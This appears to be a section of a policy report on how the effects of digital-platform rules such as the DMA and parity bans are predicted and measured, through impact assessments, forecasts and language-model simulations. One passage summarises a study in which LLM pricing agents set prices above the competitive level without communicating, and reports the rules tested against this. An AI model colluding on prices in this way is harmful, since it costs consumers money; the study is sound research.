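Critics of short tests argue that a rule's main benefits or harms may come from firms that enter the market or invest years later. Seo, Wang and Parkes (2026), in *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration*, model one such delayed effect. A platform announces how long it will wait before copying a seller's successful product, and sellers decide whether to develop new ones. In markets with many specialised sellers, early copying drove sellers out of their niches and toward safer products, which reduced variety and welfare. A two-month test of early copying could miss this loss, because shoppers might see a cheaper copy at once but the test would not show which products sellers had decided not to develop. The model makes the simplifying assumption that the platform takes all of a product's sales once it copies it. A forward-looking platform in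 the model also chose to wait without any rule.

The objection is weaker where joining is cheap. In Sullivan's data, the number of restaurant listings on delivery apps rose by between 2.5% and 14% within six months of a cap. The objection is stronger for search engines. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which users click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, too little to win users. But their model contains only Google and Bing, so no new firm can enter. They also found that each doubling of data adds about the same improvement. Bing would need about three doublings to match Google, and a start-up with a thousandth of Google's data would need ten, so sharing would improve the start-up's results about three times as much as Bing's. Their experiment could not test whether that would be enough to attract users or investors.

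A regulator could run a staged roll-out for two or three years to give new firms time to enter the market. Users in regions where the rule starts later would miss any benefits in the meantime. Even with the extra time, the test might understate entry, because a start-up weighs its costs against all the customers it could reach, and many of them would live where the rule does not yet apply.

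## Predicting effects with impact assessments, forecasters and simulated agents

Structural models and staged roll-outs need data and time that lawmakers rarely have while they draft a law. Lawmakers usually rely on an *impact assessment*, in which officials estimate a proposal's effects before a parliament votes on it. They can also search systematically for ways a rule might go wrong, ask experts for forecasts, or use language models to simulate the firms and users.

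### How officials assess a proposal

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) for the DMA follows the usual steps. Officials describe the problem, its causes and how it would develop if nobody acted, a forecast called the *baseline* that serves as the counterfactual. They then set objectives, draw up policy options and estimate how each would affect businesses, consumers, jobs and public authorities. After comparing the options, they choose one and explain how they will monitor the results. The DMA options ranged from a fixed list of gatekeepers with immediate duties to a flexible system based on the Commission's judgment, and officials chose one in between.

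The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body inside the Commission, rejected the first version of the Digital Markets Act's impact assessment in November 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records that the board found the report unfinished and short of evidence, and asked how each regulated practice would affect each group. Officials submitted a new version on 6 December, and the board cleared it with reservations four days later. The Commission published its proposal for the act on 15 December.

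The Lisbon Council, a think tank, objected in *Is the Proposed Digital Markets Act the Cure for Europe's Platform Ills?* (2021) that the assessment still did not evaluate the law's individual prohibitions and obligations. This gap mattered because the self-preferencing rule alone later had quite different results for maps, flights and hotels.

### What the Commission predicted for the DMA

The board's opinion reproduces the main estimates from the draft.

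| Predicted effect | Amount | How officials arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated markets | Concentration index down by up to 0.25 for users and 0.11 for revenue | Upper bound; the cautious estimate was no change |
| Cross-border online trade preserved | €92.8 billion | Assumes the DMA keeps the EU market whole |
| Economic growth | €12–23 billion | Model of research spending, using 2014 data |
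| Innovation | €221–323 billion over ten years | Firms spend on research instead of takeovers |
| Gain to consumers | €13 billion a year | Assumes the DMA closes the competitive gap between gatekeepers and rivals |
| Cost to gatekeepers | €21–28 million a year | 20 staff at each of 15 to 20 firms |
| Cost to the Commission | €16.7 million a year | 80 staff, plus experts and IT |
| Cost to national authorities | €6 million a year | 3.5 staff in each country |

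Even the smallest benefit in euros is more than 200 times the total cost, so the case for the law depended on the benefits.

Some of the benefit estimates are weak. The concentration index is the one used earlier for website vendors, but apparently on a scale where a monopoly scores 1 instead of 10,000. On that scale, a fall of 0.25 would take a market from an 80–20 split between two firms to something like 55–33–12 among three. The board's table also lists €12–23 billion twice, once as growth and once as research investment, with the same explanation, so adding up the table would count it twice.

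The predicted trade benefit has the oddest origin. Europe's cross-border online trade was worth €143 billion in 2019, and online marketplaces were projected to handle 65% of it by 2025. Multiplying the two gives €93 billion, almost exactly the predicted benefit. As the Lisbon Council pointed out, a benefit that large implies that all of this trade would disappear without the DMA. If a patchwork of national laws had instead reduced it by 5%, the benefit would have been €4.6 billion.

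The consumer figure estimates the benefit of success but not its likelihood. Cullen International's *Digital Markets Act*, the background study for the assessment, likewise estimated that "unlocking the full potential" of platforms could add €43.7 billion to €174.5 billion to GDP over ten years. Neither estimate accounts for gatekeepers complying in ways that help nobody.

### What the 2026 review could measure

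The European Commission's April 2026 review counted some results, such as the more than 40 companies using the new data portability tools, but it put no euro value on these benefits and gave no figure for gatekeepers' costs. The accompanying staff document concludes that it is too early to revise the law because the "factual basis is too limited". The review therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 2020 predictions.

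Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026) argue in *Assessing and Improving the DMA's Impact* that officials appear to have underestimated the DMA's costs, since the gatekeepers and the Commission seem to be using more staff than forecast. Their think tank, CERRE, received support or input for the project from Amazon, Apple and Google, and from regulators and smaller rivals such as DuckDuckGo.

Officials had budgeted about €1.4 million a year per gatekeeper for gathering data, monitoring and enforcement, or €9.9 million for all seven. A study commissioned by CCIA, a technology trade association, put the cost at €1 billion a year, about a hundred times as much. Feasey and colleagues criticise that figure too, because it extrapolates from one gatekeeper's claims. Neither figure includes the harm to users from delayed products or the bookings hotels lost when Google changed its search page.

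*The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that the Commission's review ignored large costs and contained no responses from gatekeepers. The first criticism has some merit, but the second is wrong, because the Commission used gatekeepers' compliance reports and monitoring data and discussed their consultation responses.

Better reporting by gatekeepers could have narrowed the gap in the evidence. In October 2023 the Commission asked them to report data such as how many users switched services. Some supplied more than others, judging by the public versions of their reports, and some told Feasey and colleagues that collecting such data was not their responsibility. Feasey and colleagues recommend that the Commission use its legal powers to demand a fixed set of *output indicators*, which record what users and businesses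 did with their new options. Market shares and prices, which they call *outcome indicators*, change later and depend on many other factors.

An assessment could make its predictions in the same units, for example that a tenth of iPhone users who see the choice screen will pick another browser. Anyone with the data could check that two years later, unlike a predicted €323 billion gain in innovation.

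### How accurate official cost estimates have been

Environmental and workplace safety rules have a longer record. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared American agencies' forecasts of total direct cost with later measurements for 25 rules. The agencies had overestimated the cost of 12 and underestimated that of six. Firms often found cheaper ways to comply than the agencies had expected. Agencies also overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove. Removing less pollution costs less, so a cost below the forecast can mean that the rule did less good than planned.

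Other surveys find the same tendency, but counting how many rules had their costs overestimated can exaggerate it. Suppose a type of rule costs €60 million in three cases out of four, and €180 million in the fourth because something goes badly wrong. The average is €90 million. An agency that predicts €90 million every time is right on average, yet it overestimates the cost of three rules in four. Comparing total predicted spending with total actual spending avoids this problem.

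Forecasts of benefits look no better. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* summarises case studies of 22 rules or requirements by the research group Resources for the Future. Regulators overestimated benefits by at least 25% in 10 cases, were fairly accurate in six and underestimated benefits in six. Cato generally favours less regulation, but the counts come from Resources for the Future.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examines 13 major rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency to learn why forecasts and outcomes differ. Most of the studies it reviews look at how firms complied, which is also the hardest part of a platform rule to forecast. An agency can ask what a chimney filter costs, but a gatekeeper may respond to a rule by redesigning its page, charging a new fee or withholding a product. This may be why the DMA's costs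 seem to have been underestimated, contrary to the usual pattern.

### Writing out how a rule could fail

A *pre-mortem* is a quick way to look for such responses. The members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise, which makes it easier for people to voice doubts about a plan their colleagues support.

In *"Dark logic"*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2015) proposed a more systematic way to predict how public health programmes might cause harm. Planners often draw a logic model, a chain of steps from a programme to its intended result. Bonell and colleagues suggest also drawing a *dark logic model*, which traces the steps to a harmful result. Planners build it from theory, the record of similar programmes and talks with people on the ground. Their example is an English youth-work programme that was meant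 to reduce teenage pregnancy but appeared to increase it.

A ban on price parity clauses is meant to free up pricing, which should lower commissions and make rooms cheaper. A dark logic model traces how the ban could instead raise room prices through showrooming, which booking sites raised as an objection. The last column shows what researchers later found in Europe.

| Step toward the opposite effect | What to record before the ban | What happened |
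|---|---|---|
| Hotels undercut the booking site on their own websites | Prices in each sales channel | French chains barely changed online prices |
| Guests search on the site but book direct | Bookings by channel | Some guests left the sites, mostly for the phone or the desk |
| The site earns less and spends less on search tools | The site's spending in each country | Nobody measured it |
| Travellers find it harder to compare hotels | Time spent searching, number of hotels viewed | Nobody measured it |
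| Hotels face less competition and raise prices | Room prices and occupancy | No study found a measurable rise in room prices |

The table also helps forecasters avoid trusting a story just because it is persuasive. If each step has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the full chain of five steps has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of happening. In a shorter chain, the site lowers the ranking of hotels that are cheaper elsewhere, and the hotels respond by keeping their prices uniform. If each of these two steps also has a 60% chance, the chance of both is 36%. Together they lead to no effect on prices, which is closer to what researchers found for online prices in France.

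If French officials had drawn the second chain in 2015, they would have known to collect search rankings before the ban took effect. Hunold and colleagues later lacked that data.

### Asking experts to forecast

A dark logic model shows what could happen, and forecasters can estimate how likely and how large each effect would be. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts how 15 incentives would change the effort of online workers on a simple keyboard task. The experts' average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's academic rank, field and number of citations did not predict accuracy.

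Averaging forecasts works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a rule will cut prices by 2% and four forecasters predict cuts of 0%, 1%, 5% and 6%, they miss by 2.5 percentage points on average. Their average forecast, 3%, misses by only one point. If all four share a mistaken belief, though, averaging doesn't correct it.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, which opened in 2020, collects forecasts of study results before researchers know them. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* covers its first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Average forecasts predicted well which effects would be larger, but forecasters tended to overestimate the effects. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

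Most of these studies test how individuals respond to a message, payment or programme. Firms with lawyers and engineers also respond to platform rules, and there seems to be no comparable record of forecasts for such rules. Regulators could start one cheaply by asking a few dozen people to predict, for example, the change in visits to rival map services, and publishing the predictions.

Predicting the effects of a rule for AI also requires predicting AI progress, which almost everyone has underestimated, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and the general public were furthest off. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end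 of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Anyone who bases an impact assessment on current capabilities will probably misjudge both the harm a rule prevents and the cost of complying with it.

### Language models as firms and users

Researchers can also simulate the response by giving a language model a role, a goal such as maximising profit, and a description of the market and the rule. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program works out the consequences, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Comparing simulations with and without the rule gives an estimate of its effect. Unlike a structural model, the simulation needs no equation for how each participant decides.

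*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three rules against high prices. In each run, two agents using the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds without communicating. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not bring all of them down to the competitive level, the price at which neither agent gains by changing its own price alone. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect.

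An EU directive, which countries must write into national law by December 2026, requires ride-hailing platforms to explain the main factors in their automated decisions. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) studied this rule by simulating 500 drivers in Manhattan, each a language model trying to maximise its own income. The platform offered idle drivers payments to move to other areas. When drivers knew the rules behind these offers, the share they declined fell from about 80% to 25%.

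Disclosure cut the platform's profit by 3.7% when the platform sent drivers where it had just lost passengers, but did not change its profit when it used a forecast of demand to decide where to send them. Wang and Fielbaum treat the models as assistants that drivers could use to read the disclosed rules, and do not claim that the models behave like human drivers. The simulation therefore becomes more realistic as more drivers use such assistants.

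The benchmark *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (Shu and Wei, August 2026) compares nine ways of anticipating how people respond when a platform changes its rules. Across 72 cases drawn from public episodes, Shu and Wei's own simulator scored 0.84 out of 1. A risk register, which lists possible hazards and remedies, scored 0.67, and a basic policy review scored 0.33. The simulator uses equations to model how each group responds, rather than language models playing roles.

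These scores don't measure how well any method predicts real outcomes. Shu and Wei wrote the scoring rubric, which rewards a method for identifying gaming, extra moderation work and other responses that their simulator was built to represent. The simulator's average score was nearly the same in all 20 areas they covered, from search rankings to delivery apps, ranging from 0.83 to 0.84. Real forecasts would normally be more accurate in some markets than in others. The benchmark supports the idea that reviewers should ask how people will adapt, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts those adaptations correctly.

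### The Poisoned Apple effect

A simulation can also reveal a mechanism nobody had thought to look for. In January 2026, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart first reported that releasing an AI model can change which rule a regulator prefers, even if nobody uses the model. They call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect. The August version of their paper, *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), gives an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator picks the bargaining rules that give the fairest result, on a scale where 1 is an equal split.

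| | Fairness | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, before the new model | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Original rules, if kept after its release | 0.976 | – | – |
| New rules, chosen after its release | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

If the regulator kept the original rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to the rules that are now the fairest. Under those rules neither side uses the new model, but Alice still gains at Bob's expense as a side effect of guarding against it. The rule has not backfired, because the regulator has made the best available choice.

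Shapira and colleagues measured how often new AI models affect a regulator's choice of rules, using an existing set of 80,100 games in which 13 language models had bargained, traded or tried to persuade each other. They simulated releases by adding one model at a time to every possible smaller group of models, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and regulatory goal. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's earlier choice of rules was no longer the best.

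Giving the regulator more power made the problem worse at first. When it could also ban one model and its goal was fairness, the share of these cases rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games and from 12.8% to 23.3% in trading games. A ban gives the regulator more combinations to choose from, so a release has more ways to change the regulator's choice. The share eventually fell when the regulator could ban many models.

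These percentages apply only to the simulation. The simulated regulator has access to every payoff and can change the rules instantly, while the DMA took almost two years from proposal to law. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may bargain differently. The 80,100 games cover 169 pairings of models under 28 sets of rules, or about 17 games for each combination if they are evenly spread. A difference of 0.01 in fairness can change the regulator's choice, so some of the switches may be due to chance. The reported margins of error reflect the number of comparisons, not the uncertainty in each payoff.

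### Working out an outcome or remembering it

A simulation that uses a language model may correctly predict the result of France's parity ban because it simulated hotels' behavior accurately, or because the model's training data included text about the ban.

Some evidence suggests that language models can predict experimental results they haven't memorized. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern, and at 0.90 for studies that had not been published when the model was trained. But a correlation can be high even if every predicted effect is three times too large. Survey experiments also test people's reactions to text, not a company's response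 to a law.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall exact values of economic statistics from before their training data ended, so a model's "forecast" for that period could be a recollection.

Simulations are also sensitive to details that should not matter. Garra repeated an experiment in which Fish and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price. Both studies used two sets of instructions, which told the agents to maximise long-run profit but differed in their final phrases. With DeepSeek, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs under one set and 29% under the other. The same set had produced the higher prices with GPT-4, but DeepSeek's prices were lower overall. A prediction about a real rule would therefore depend on the model and the wording, and agreement between two models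 would not show that either matches real firms.

A fair test of these simulations needs rules whose effects nobody has measured yet. Google's second redesign of its European search page, in September 2026, is a good candidate. Researchers could publish dated predictions of visits to hotels, airlines and comparison sites before any study of the redesign appears. They could use several models and prompt wordings, and report every run. The simulated Google should generate its own response instead of choosing from a fixed menu.

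Researchers can still test agents on older rules if they disguise them. They could change the names and dates in the French case, then alter a fact that should change the answer, for instance by making every traveller unwilling to book directly. A ban should then have little effect on hotels' own websites, so an agent that still predicts the French results is probably repeating them from memory.

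The predictions also have to be more accurate than simple guesses. Klopack and Pierri's main estimates of the change in hotel prices after six European rule changes ranged from −4.0% to +0.3%. Predicting no change every time would have given an average error of 1.8 percentage points, and always predicting a 2% cut would have given an average error of 1.25 points. Always predicting a 9% cut, the figure for Germany in the economists' own 2016 draft, would have given an average error of 7.3 points.

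## Which design features came before unintended results

A forecast such as "hotel prices will fall by 2%" can be accurate only because researchers have already measured the effects of similar bans. For a new kind of rule, a lawmaker can check whether earlier rules with the same design features as the draft had unintended results.

### Seven questions to ask of a draft

The cases told so far suggest seven questions. The words in italics are column headings in the table that follows.

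- Does the draft name a form of conduct, such as a contract clause or a fee, and leave other ways to the same result lawful? (*Named conduct*)
- Does the regulated firm design its own compliance? (*Own design*)
- Do the businesses that the rule should help compete with one another for the same scarce space, such as the top of a results page? (*Shared space*)
- Would most users still choose the dominant service if a rival stood beside it? (*Preferred service*)
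- Could the firm drop the product or feature that the rule covers and keep most of its business in that market? (*Easy to drop*)
- Can the firm recover its losses through a price that the rule leaves alone? (*Free price*)
- Does compliance cost a small firm about as much as a large one? (*Fixed cost*)

A lawyer can answer the questions about conduct and design largely from the text. Answering those about space, prices and costs takes some knowledge of the market. Users' choices are the hardest to predict, and doing so usually takes an experiment like the one that paid Americans to try Bing.

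### Thirteen rules compared

In the table, a dash means the feature is absent. A question mark means that nobody has tested the feature or that it hardly matters to the case.

| Rule | Named conduct | Own design | Shared space | Preferred service | Easy to drop | Free price | Fixed cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide parity clauses narrowed, EU | Yes | Yes | – | ? | – | Yes | – | Intended, small; opposite for budget hotels' relative prices |
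| Ban on all parity clauses, four countries | Yes | – | – | ? | – | Yes | – | Part intended, part null |
| Google's search page, maps | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Null |
| Google's search page, flights | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Intended |
| Google's search page, hotels | – | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | – | – | Side effect: fewer direct bookings through Google |
| Android search defaults, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Intended, small |
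| WhatsApp, Italy's order | Yes | Yes | – | ? | Yes | Yes | – | Null: a fee replaced the ban |
| WhatsApp, EU order of June 2026 | – | – | – | ? | – | – | – | Intended: free access returned |
| Payment for news, Spain | Yes | – | – | ? | Yes | – | – | Opposite for small publishers |
| Payment for news, Canada | Yes | – | – | ? | Yes, for Meta | – | – | Intended for Google, null for Meta |
| Debit card fee cap, US | Yes | – | – | ? | – | Yes | – | Side effect: dearer bank accounts |
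| Delivery commission caps, US | Yes | – | Yes | ? | – | Yes | – | Opposite for independents' orders |
| GDPR | – | Yes | – | ? | Yes, for small apps | – | Yes | Side effects: fewer apps and visits |

Several marks are debatable. Booking.com gets a "yes" for own design because it offered the narrow clause as a commitment to the French, Italian and Swedish authorities. Android gets a "yes" for a free price because Google began charging phone makers in Europe for its apps after the EU's 2018 decision against it. The hotels row would read "opposite" instead of "side effect" if one counted hotels, as well as rival comparison sites, among those the ban on self-preferencing should help.

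Twelve of the thirteen rules left the firm some freedom, either by naming one form of conduct or by letting the firm design the remedy. The exception is the Commission's WhatsApp order, which restored the earlier terms. Because nearly all the rules left some freedom, that feature cannot explain why some worked and others failed.

The two WhatsApp rows are still the best evidence that naming conduct matters, because they concern the same firm and product in the same year. Meta responded to Italy's order by charging a fee, which the Commission's order then removed. But the Commission had already seen Meta's response to Italy, so it may have written a better rule mainly because it acted later.

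People who complain about the DMA often blame the gatekeepers' freedom to design their own compliance. A group of online travel companies and other specialised search firms went further in a draft letter to the Commission in November 2024. They accused Google of designing its changes to set travel sites against their suppliers and stir up a political backlash against the law, according to Skift's *Online Travel to Google* (2024). The hotel results are consistent with that accusation, though they do not show a motive. The flights results fit it poorly, because airlines and smaller comparison sites both gained visits from a page Google designed under the same rule in the same months.

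In the table, three of the seven rules that let firms design their own compliance clearly reached their aim, compared with one of the six that did not. Spain's news law and the delivery caps, the two clearest reversals, gave firms no part in the design. However, letting firms design their own compliance seems to bring delay and breaches of the law. On the day the Commission fined Google over its search page, it also fined the company €430 million for restricting how businesses on Google Play could direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

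### Why maps and flights came out differently

Google removed its own unit from both kinds of search, but users of the two services reacted differently. People who lost the clickable map typed "Google Maps" instead. Pape, Fróes Do Vale and colleagues (2026), whose lead author also co-wrote the maps study, compared EU countries with other European countries. They found that total visits to Google Flights fell by 30% and unique visitors by 42%, while searches for it by name did not rise. They conclude that Google Flights had owed its popularity to its place on the results page.

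Users' preference for the dominant service therefore distinguishes these two cases better than any other feature. It may not fully explain the difference, because only the rival flight sites got new links. The evidence for that preference is also the outcome it is meant to explain. Before January 2024, a lawmaker could have guessed that people were more attached to Google Maps than to Google Flights, but nobody had measured it.

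Google gave airlines a unit of their own, while hotels lost part of a unit that had sent them guests. None of the seven questions covers this difference, and the text of the DMA does not distinguish between hotels and airlines. A reader could have found the difference only in Google's compliance plan, and only by asking where the old unit's users had been going.

Harm also occurred where the expected design feature was missing or seemed to matter little. Under the narrower parity rule, budget hotels' own websites undercut the booking sites less often, and no feature in the table explains why. The GDPR is the only rule in the table with largely fixed costs, and those costs probably explain little of the drop in visits to small websites.

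### What thirteen cases can bear

The "easy to drop" column separates the outcomes most clearly in the expected direction. Of the seven rules where the firm could easily drop the product, only the flights change clearly reached its aim, compared with three of the other six. This makes sense because a firm that can easily drop a product may withdraw it rather than comply. The survival of Google News in Germany, where free licences made staying cheap, supports this explanation.

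The numbers alone are weak evidence. If the feature made no difference and the four successes fell at random among the thirteen rules, a gap at least this wide in this direction would still appear more than one time in five. Finding one such gap among seven columns is therefore unsurprising. Changing a single mark also shifts the comparison, which becomes one in six against three in seven if Meta could not in fact do without rival assistants on WhatsApp.

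The table has more serious problems than its small number of cases. Anyone who fills in a table like this already knows how each case ended, and the seven questions come from studying the failures. The cases are also not a representative sample, because economists study contested rules, and a rule that worked without controversy is less likely to attract a paper. Many of the cases, including the Belgian parity ban, were followed for only a short time. The questions are therefore useful to lawmakers as prompts, much like a pre-mortem. To learn whether they predict anything, someone would have to answer them for a few dozen draft rules before the rules apply, then check the results some years later.

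### Who foresaw the results

Most of these rules prompted strong predictions, usually from people with money at stake. Klopack and Pierri recount that Booking.com and other intermediaries condemned the French ban of 2015, arguing that it could set off a price war and hurt hotels' margins. Hotels disagreed with one another. Accor, Europe's largest chain, welcomed the switch to narrow clauses because it gave hotels back control of their prices. InterContinental and others pressed for a full ban so that hotels could also control the prices on their own websites.

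| Who | What they expected | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com and other intermediaries | A price war that hurts hotels' margins | French chains cut phone and desk prices by 5.3% and barely moved online prices; nobody measured margins |
| Booking sites | Guests search on the site and book elsewhere, so the site invests less | Sites lost about 2 points of French chains' room nights; nobody measured investment |
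| German competition authority | Little gain from narrow clauses; lower commissions from a full ban | Prices fell about 1.5% with narrow clauses; its own inquiry found no such cut in commissions |
| Economic theory | A full ban lowers prices on booking sites and hotels' websites | The clearest cut came by phone and at the desk |
| Google | Large comparison sites gain at the expense of airlines and hotels | Airlines gained visits, the largest comparison sites did not; hotels lost some direct bookings |
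| European Commission | Ending self-preferencing opens markets to rivals | It did for flights and did not for maps |
| Apple, 2025 | More features will reach the EU late | Siri AI did not launch on European iPhones in 2026 |

Booking.com warned of both a price war and lost investment. A price war would make rooms cheaper, which was the purpose of the ban, while the argument about lost investment implied that rooms would become more expensive. Because these effects are opposite, one of the warnings was likely to look right.

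There is some evidence on three of the harms that platforms warned of or that their arguments implied. Room prices did not measurably rise after the parity bans. Airlines did not lose visits after Google's redesign. Hotels did lose direct bookings through Google, though probably only a small share of the total. One of the three predictions was therefore right, the same rate expected from guessing at random between a gain, no change and a loss. Three cases are far too few to show that self-interested warnings are worthless, but they give no sign that such warnings are more accurate than chance.

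Warnings about the firm's own conduct have a much better record, because the firm can make them come true. Apple said its list of delayed features would grow, and it did. Meta said it would stop carrying news in Canada, and it did. Lawmakers should take such warnings seriously as evidence of what a firm may do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would persist. Facebook restored news in Australia after a week.

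Regulators and economists did not clearly do better. Ma and colleagues point out that much of the research had expected the French ban to work through booking sites and hotels' websites, but its main effect was on the telephone channel. Large technology companies have long told critics that competition is one click away, and enforcers hoped that removing Google's maps link would let people find other services. Researchers who studied the change write in ProMarket that both were too optimistic.

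Regulators have an interest in reporting that these rules work, and companies in reporting that they don't. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, states that freeing hotels to set their own prices has lowered prices for users, but the studies of hotel prices all predate that change. The trade body Airlines UK, commenting on Britain's own digital markets law, says that the European redesign made flight searches harder and that prices on the search page do not always match those on the airline's website. Calzada and colleagues found more visits to airlines' sites, but they did not measure how easily people found a flight, so their finding does not contradict Airlines UK.

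According to *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026), gatekeepers told the Commission that opening their services to rivals is expensive and endangers privacy and security. Some of these warnings remain untested because few people yet use the links between messaging services that the law requires, which makes both the benefits and the harms hard to observe.

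### How older remedies fared

Past antitrust cases, in which competition authorities ordered firms to change their conduct, offer a check on the table because other people chose and scored them. *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025), written for the European Commission, lists all 108 of the Commission's antitrust decisions from 2003 to 2022, apart from cartel cases, and examines twelve important ones in depth. It draws on interviews with officials, the firms and other companies in each market, and gives a score for each of the thirteen remedies in those twelve cases. The result for one remedy was inconclusive. Firms fully carried out nine of the other twelve, but only five of the twelve fully achieved their aim. Another five partly achieved it and two failed.

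The gap between nine and five matters most here because it shows that a firm can fully obey an order without the order achieving its purpose. The clearest example is the 2004 order that made Microsoft offer Windows without its media player. Microsoft complied, and the study rates the remedy as fully carried out but not effective. Like the maps change, it removed a dominant firm's advantage but gave users no new reason to go elsewhere.

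The scores are also evidence on whether firms should design their own remedies. In six of the twelve conclusive cases, the firm had offered commitments, which the Commission then made binding. Two of these fully worked, four partly worked and none failed. Of the six remedies the Commission imposed, three fully worked, one partly worked and two failed. These results reflect less badly on firm-designed remedies than critics of the DMA suggest. However, EU law requires the Commission to let other companies comment on a commitment before it becomes binding, whereas under the DMA a gatekeeper can launch its own design and hear the objections afterwards.

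Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, a post by some of the study's co-authors, reports that remedies about conduct worked less well than those that made a firm sell assets or give up facilities such as airport slots. The difference depends on the three oldest remedies, all conduct remedies from 2004 and 2007. Three of the five later conduct remedies fully worked, compared with two of the four other later remedies.

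The scores differ far more by date. None of the seven remedies from before 2013 fully worked, while all five since then with conclusive results did. The co-authors think the Commission has become better at designing remedies. It may well have, but they also explain that a remedy meant only to stop a practice counts as effective once it is carried out, so a remedy with a modest aim can score highly. Meanwhile, the Commission has widened many of its simpler orders, which now often forbid any conduct with the same or an equivalent effect. The DMA takes this approach to hotel prices.

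This evidence does not cover recent orders against the largest platforms. The researchers left out cases still before the courts, including three against Google. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, finds that authorities have mainly used remedies that regulate companies' conduct in digital markets, and recommends checking their effects afterwards.

In 2017, the Commission ordered Google to treat rival shopping services equally. *Remedies for Self-Preferencing* (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, 2026) compared results pages in three European countries with American ones after that order and again after the DMA. Google changed the layout and labels both times. In an online simulation, the changes brought rivals somewhat more clicks, with the increase depending on the layout, the labels and how well people knew the rival's brand. Remedies that Google had proposed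 before 2017 did little, and further changes to the page could wipe out even that small effect. The project was partly funded by Fairsearch, an alliance of companies that had lobbied for action against Google, and a finding that mild remedies achieve little suits companies that want stronger ones.

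## Where the record points for AI assistants and AI models

The rules that lawmakers have begun to write for AI assistants and AI models share many of these design features. They are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so every statement below about those effects is a forecast. The table uses the same feature names as the comparison of thirteen earlier rules.

| Rule | Aim | Design features present |
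|---|---|---|
| EU order on Android | Let rival assistants do on a phone what Google's Gemini can do | Own design, easy to drop (feature by feature), fixed cost |
| EU order on search data | Give rivals data that only Google collects at scale | Preferred service, fixed cost |
| EU duties for ChatGPT's search function | Make OpenAI assess and reduce risks to the public | Named conduct, own design |
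| Computing-power line in the EU AI Act | Put the heaviest duties on the most capable models | Named conduct, fixed cost |
| Revenue line in New York's RAISE Act | Make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Own design, fixed cost |
| Labels on AI-made content | Stop such content from deceiving people | Named conduct |
| Approval before release (proposed) | Keep dangerous models off the market | Named conduct, fixed cost |

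### Rival assistants on Android

The two DMA proceedings that the Commission opened in January 2026 ended on 16 July with binding orders to Google. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), about 60% of EU users have an Android device. Rival assistants get only restricted access to the Android functions that make an assistant useful.

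A phone user must be able to call up an assistant, and the assistant must know what the user is doing, be able to act in other apps and have processing power. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android features that meet these needs. One is screen automation, which Android currently reserves for Google's own services. With it, a user could ask an assistant to buy everything on a shopping list, and the assistant would open the list in a separate window, read it and fill a basket in the supermarket's app while the user does something else.

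Google must open the features free of charge by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

Google may restrict five of the features, including screen automation, to certified assistants. It must publish the certification criteria by 1 May 2027 and decide each application within four weeks. Independent bodies will also certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that Google will judge its own competitors on vague criteria. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to test than whether an interface works. In an earlier order to Apple, the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper choose which third parties benefit. The final terms gave Google seven months more than the April draft for most features, and they make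 fewer of its progress reports public.

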